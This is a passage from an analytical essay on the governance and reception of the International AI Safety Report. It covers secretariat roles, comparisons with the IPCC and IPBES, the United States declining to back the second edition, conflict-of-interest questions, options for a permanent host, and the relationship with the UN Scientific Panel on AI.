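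The secretariat's role is harder for outsiders to check. Clare said on the podcast that the staff at the UK AI Security Institute were responsible only for delivery, and that Mila, Bengio's institute, contracted the writers. That keeps the writers off the British government's payroll. Under the 2024 rules, however, the secretariat also collates the panel's comments and works with the Chair to settle the panel's disagreements. British officials can therefore help mediate a dispute involving the UK's nominee. Even an honest summary of 30 countries' comments involves choices about what to emphasise. There is no sign that the staff have abused this position, but publishing the comments would make the secretariat much easier to trust.

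The IPCC gives governments far more control. Its scientists write the underlying reports from peer-reviewed research, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues say this political support has brought the findings directly into national and international policy. But the process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

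That timetable would be too slow for AI. A cycle that began at Bletchley Park would produce its first report between late 2028 and late 2030. Line-by-line approval would also have let governments hold up sentences they disliked. Without it, Bengio could publish the second edition even without an American nominee. The disadvantage of not requiring approval is that no government has committed itself to any of the findings.

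The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, offers a possible compromise. Its member states help decide the scope of an assessment and approve the summary, usually with less detailed scrutiny than at the IPCC. The Report could have governments discuss its scope in public but leave the findings to the scientists. This would have suited the decision to drop bias and the environment, which was more a choice of priorities than a scientific judgment.

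Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to involve governments in writing its own AI reports. The UN instead created a panel of individual experts, which has faced a similar problem of trust. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not yet explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

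## How governments and critics have received the Report

Ministers have welcomed the Report and legislators have cited it, but tracing a particular decision to it is much harder. The United States supported the first full report but declined to support the second.

### At the summits

The interim report came out just before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Later that year, the host institute, then abbreviated as UK AISI, said it hoped the Report would give countries a shared baseline for understanding the risks. It hoped they would then define "tomorrow's red lines" by agreeing in advance which harms worried them and how to detect them.

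The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from that plan. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, had promised that the findings would inform "crucial discussions" there, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. But the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", as quoted in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the summit marked a major shift in global policy, and the EU backed away from its strictest proposals.

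The UK sponsored the Report but did not sign the leaders' declaration, the main text of the summit that the Report was published to inform. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity in it on global governance.

Expectations for the India summit a year later were lower. Bengio told Transformer beforehand that he did not expect treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. The second edition had its own session on 20 February 2026, and Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) includes a transcript. Four of the five speakers had a part in the Report and, unsurprisingly, spoke warmly of it: Bengio, the senior advisers Alondra Nelson and Lee Tiedrich, and Adam Beaumont, who directs the UK AI Security Institute.

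The fifth speaker, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, was clearer about what a government wants from such a document. She pointed out that Singapore builds no airliners but has to care about aircraft safety because it runs a large airport, and she took the same view of AI. She wanted policymakers to turn safety research into "operable guardrails". Her example was a law, introduced the year before, that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once they know about them. The law predates the Report's second edition, and Teo did not credit the Report with it.

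### Citations and decisions

Hansard (2026) records that Lord Tarassenko cited the second edition in the House of Lords on the day it came out, referring to its finding that capabilities were improving faster than expected. He asked whether the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would set up an expert commission on progress towards superintelligent AI, convened jointly by the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests of advanced models in the previous couple of months, but he did not take up the proposal for a commission. This was a friendly setting for the Report, since the same government commissioned it and runs its secretariat.

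A month later, an MP or peer asked in writing what international cooperation contributed to the UK's AI strategy. Baroness Lloyd's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the Report "an important foundation for international collaboration". She presented it as a diplomatic achievement and did not use its findings to justify a policy. The Australian government's page on the second edition by Bengio and colleagues summarises the findings and names four Australian organisations that contributed. The page helps publicise the results at home, as panel members agree to do, but it is not evidence that they influenced a decision either.

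If lawmakers or officials gave one of its findings as a reason for a law or policy, that would be clear evidence of the Report's influence. The Report could also have influence without being cited. For example, an official who reads its pages on biological weapons may write a better briefing for a minister. Nelson argued at the India session that policymakers otherwise get much of their information about AI from journalism.

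The Report's mandate makes its influence hard to see. Bengio said at the same session that a step was missing between the Report and political decisions. He wanted scientists, economists and social scientists to set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each. Nelson thought the second edition already partly did this by noting policy implications at the end of its sections.

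A list of policy options would probably make the Report more useful to ministries with few technical staff. It would also make the Report much harder to keep neutral, because leaving an option out is a political choice. Bengio campaigns for licensing and compulsory insurance, so sceptical governments would trust the list only if someone else drew it up.

### The United States declines to back the second edition

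The US Department of Commerce had a nominee on the panel in 2024 and 2025, but the second edition listed none. Bengio confirmed at its launch that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

"Sign" is used loosely here. A country shows its support only by having a nominee on the list, so the United States was refusing a very weak form of association.

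Nobody has established why. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. More public evidence supports the second explanation. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, shortly before the Report came out. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. Linford's *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (2026) reports that a year later the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the same council that his country "totally rejects" global AI rules.

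But the timing does not quite fit that explanation. Thirty countries, probably including the United States, still backed the Second Key Update in November 2025, two months after the first Security Council statement. A government acting purely on principle could have withdrawn its nominee in September. A government can also oppose global rules and still accept a review of evidence that does not recommend any. Without the American comments on the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular passage caused the refusal.

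The United States still takes part in some international discussions of AI. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, where she stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Linford also reported in September that the United States had opened talks with China on AI safety.

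The practical effect on the Report was small, because American academics remained among the senior advisers and the leading American AI companies still reviewed the draft. The political effect was greater, because the Report no longer has the support of both the United States and China, and the US government, which has the most direct authority over those companies, has no formal connection with it. Bengio commented that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

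### Supporters and critics

Some of the Report's more valuable support comes from people who dislike much of the talk about AI catastrophe. After the first full report, Sayash Kapoor told Princeton University that it was an important evidence-based overview. He also complained that the wider debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation about existential risk, and thought Vance was partly reacting to that. But he warned that companies would take greater risks if governments disavowed safety outright. Kapoor helped write the Report, so he is not an outside judge, but he would have had little reason to praise it if he had thought it alarmist.

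In an objection related to the Irish nominee's complaint about the negative tone, Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim report dealt only with risks, although many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits. It also left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already having large effects on society. The best reply, from the same paper, is that a wider scope would slow the work down and create more opportunities for disagreement, and some governments might worry that it diluted the discussion of risk. Pouget and colleagues still called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks.

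Teo worried that policymakers would lose interest if discussions of AI safety neglected "near and present dangers". She said that almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and she wanted more attention to cyberattacks. She was discussing cooperation in Southeast Asia, not specifically the Report, which covers both harmful images and cyberattacks. Her concern about emphasis could still apply to the Report, since ministers who have to answer constituents about fake images may not read its pages on loss of control.

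Critics who publicly call the Report too cautious are hard to find, though there is a reasonable case that it is. Bengio said in India that scientists advising policymakers should claim only what they are "totally sure about", and that they need a group to catch one another's biases. That rule protects governments from false alarms, but it also delays warnings about new risks, for which there is little evidence at first. The UN Scientific Panel described the same problem in a press release that Xinhua quoted, saying that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The second edition's half-hour figure for programming tasks that AI can do reliably was out of date within weeks, an example of caution leading to underestimation.

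A bolder Report would probably lose contributors such as Kapoor, which would make it much less valuable to sceptical governments. The second edition partly avoids this trade-off by including forecasts and scenarios, which describe what might happen without presenting it as established.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) argues that the Chair's interests have received too little scrutiny. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, citing Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as Chair. The government prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires but has not published it. A separate British programme, the Alignment Project, awarded Bengio's nonprofit LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months while he sat on the programme's advisory board.

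Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing. A minister told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, and Mila was a practical choice because it could employ writers who answered to the Chair. The minister's answer did not address what interests the board's members had declared or whether any had stepped aside from discussions. Kahl's main point is that each body may check its own decision properly while nobody checks how Bengio's roles affect one another. The government could easily answer part of this by publishing a summary of the assessment.

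AI companies' views of the Report are less clear. Many reviewed the second edition, so they presumably consider it worth their time. According to Linford, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN for global rules in September 2026. Such rules would need an agreed account of the evidence, but the request doesn't show what either of them thinks of the Report.

### The search for a permanent host

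In January 2025, the UK promised to run the secretariat until a long-term host was chosen, and it expected discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes to inform that choice. Baroness Lloyd confirmed in a written answer on 17 March 2026 that the UK was still the secretariat. No permanent host seems to have emerged since.

It is also unclear whether Bengio is still Chair. According to Kahl, his last documented term ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl could not find a renewal. Bengio had said in India that February that he was committed to supporting such reports in future, so the paperwork may just be missing. Even so, the Report has no permanent host, and there should be a clear record of who leads it.

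Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts in 2024 on competence, independence from governments and companies, robustness against political and commercial disputes, and inclusion of countries from around the world.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
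| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network had the most relevant expertise, but it included only ten countries and the EU, and China was not a member. The OECD had long produced technical reports every year, but it generally works by consensus among 38 mostly wealthy members, and China is only a partner. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies, avoids much of this geopolitical problem, but its funding often comes project by project and it might have less standing with companies.

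The American refusal makes the International Science Council look like a better candidate than it did in 2024, provided that several governments guaranteed its funding for some years. The United States could obstruct a consensus at the OECD, where it is a member, and it was also one of the main members of the network.

Staying with the UK is the easiest option, and Pouget and colleagues accepted that it might be necessary for a time. But it leaves the Report dependent on one government's priorities, which can change. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with the idea of a scientific report of global appeal, but also describes a sharp turn in British AI policy.

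The Claire Dennis on the secretariat's staff in January 2025 may be the 2024 paper's co-author of that name, but this is unconfirmed. The Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis* describes the co-author as a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a former US diplomat, and UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis* adds that she has worked on building scientific consensus about AI's risks. Neither description mentions the secretariat, and the staff list that Bengio published in November 2025 includes no one named Dennis. Scott Singer, another co-author, links the paper to the Report more firmly, because the Carnegie Endowment lists him as an author of the second edition by Bengio and colleagues.

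### The UN Scientific Panel as partner or successor

The UN Scientific Panel has a permanent institutional home, which the Report lacks. Both review existing research and avoid recommending policies, but they differ in most other respects.

| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | British commission after the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Experts | Over 100, including 32 nominees of governments and international bodies | 40, serving in a personal capacity |
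| Leadership | A Chair chosen by the UK | Two co-chairs elected by the members |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |
| Output in 2026 | Second edition in February | Preliminary report in July, brief in September |

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the panel. The General Assembly appointed the 40 whom the Secretary-General proposed, no more than two of them of the same nationality. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026.

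The panel has also worked quickly, publishing its preliminary report four months after that meeting and then the brief on the Hugging Face breach in September. Thematic briefs like this one serve much the same purpose as the Key Updates.

The panel's findings do not need UN approval, so the two bodies are more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. They had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might weaken the treatment of risk without gaining the legitimacy of government participation.

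Merging the Report with the UN's panel would settle who hosts the Report and give it a mandate from the whole UN membership. It would also spare governments two overlapping reviews, both led by Bengio. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most workable. The UN hardly treats the Report as a partner at present. Its FAQ describes the panel as the first global scientific body devoted exclusively to AI and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", without mentioning the Report.

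The strongest argument for keeping both the Report and the UN panel is that the Report can go into more depth. The UN panel's 40 members have to cover agriculture, culture and child safety as well as dangerous capabilities, while the Report's 33 writers can concentrate on a few risks. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could reproduce the technical knowledge of the British institute's staff. Also, if politics or a lack of money stopped one review, the other could continue.

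Moving the Report to the UN would not end the arguments about its independence, because the UN has political difficulties of its own. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with credibility. The UN requires panel members to disclose their interests, and Kahl cites its selection process as a good example. But Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

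On balance, keeping both makes sense for now, but only if the Report remains the more detailed of the two and resumes regular updates. Having the same person lead both makes coordination easier, but it also makes agreement between them less convincing as independent confirmation. A different Chair for the third edition would help with that.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN could formally request the specialised report each year as evidence for its own report, while leaving the writers independent. They also pointed out that a good report can have influence without a formal agreement. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006, fed into the UN's work without one. The next UN dialogue on AI governance will take place in New York in 2027. If a third edition came out early that year, following the timing of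 the last two, the UN panel could draw on it for the report it presents there.
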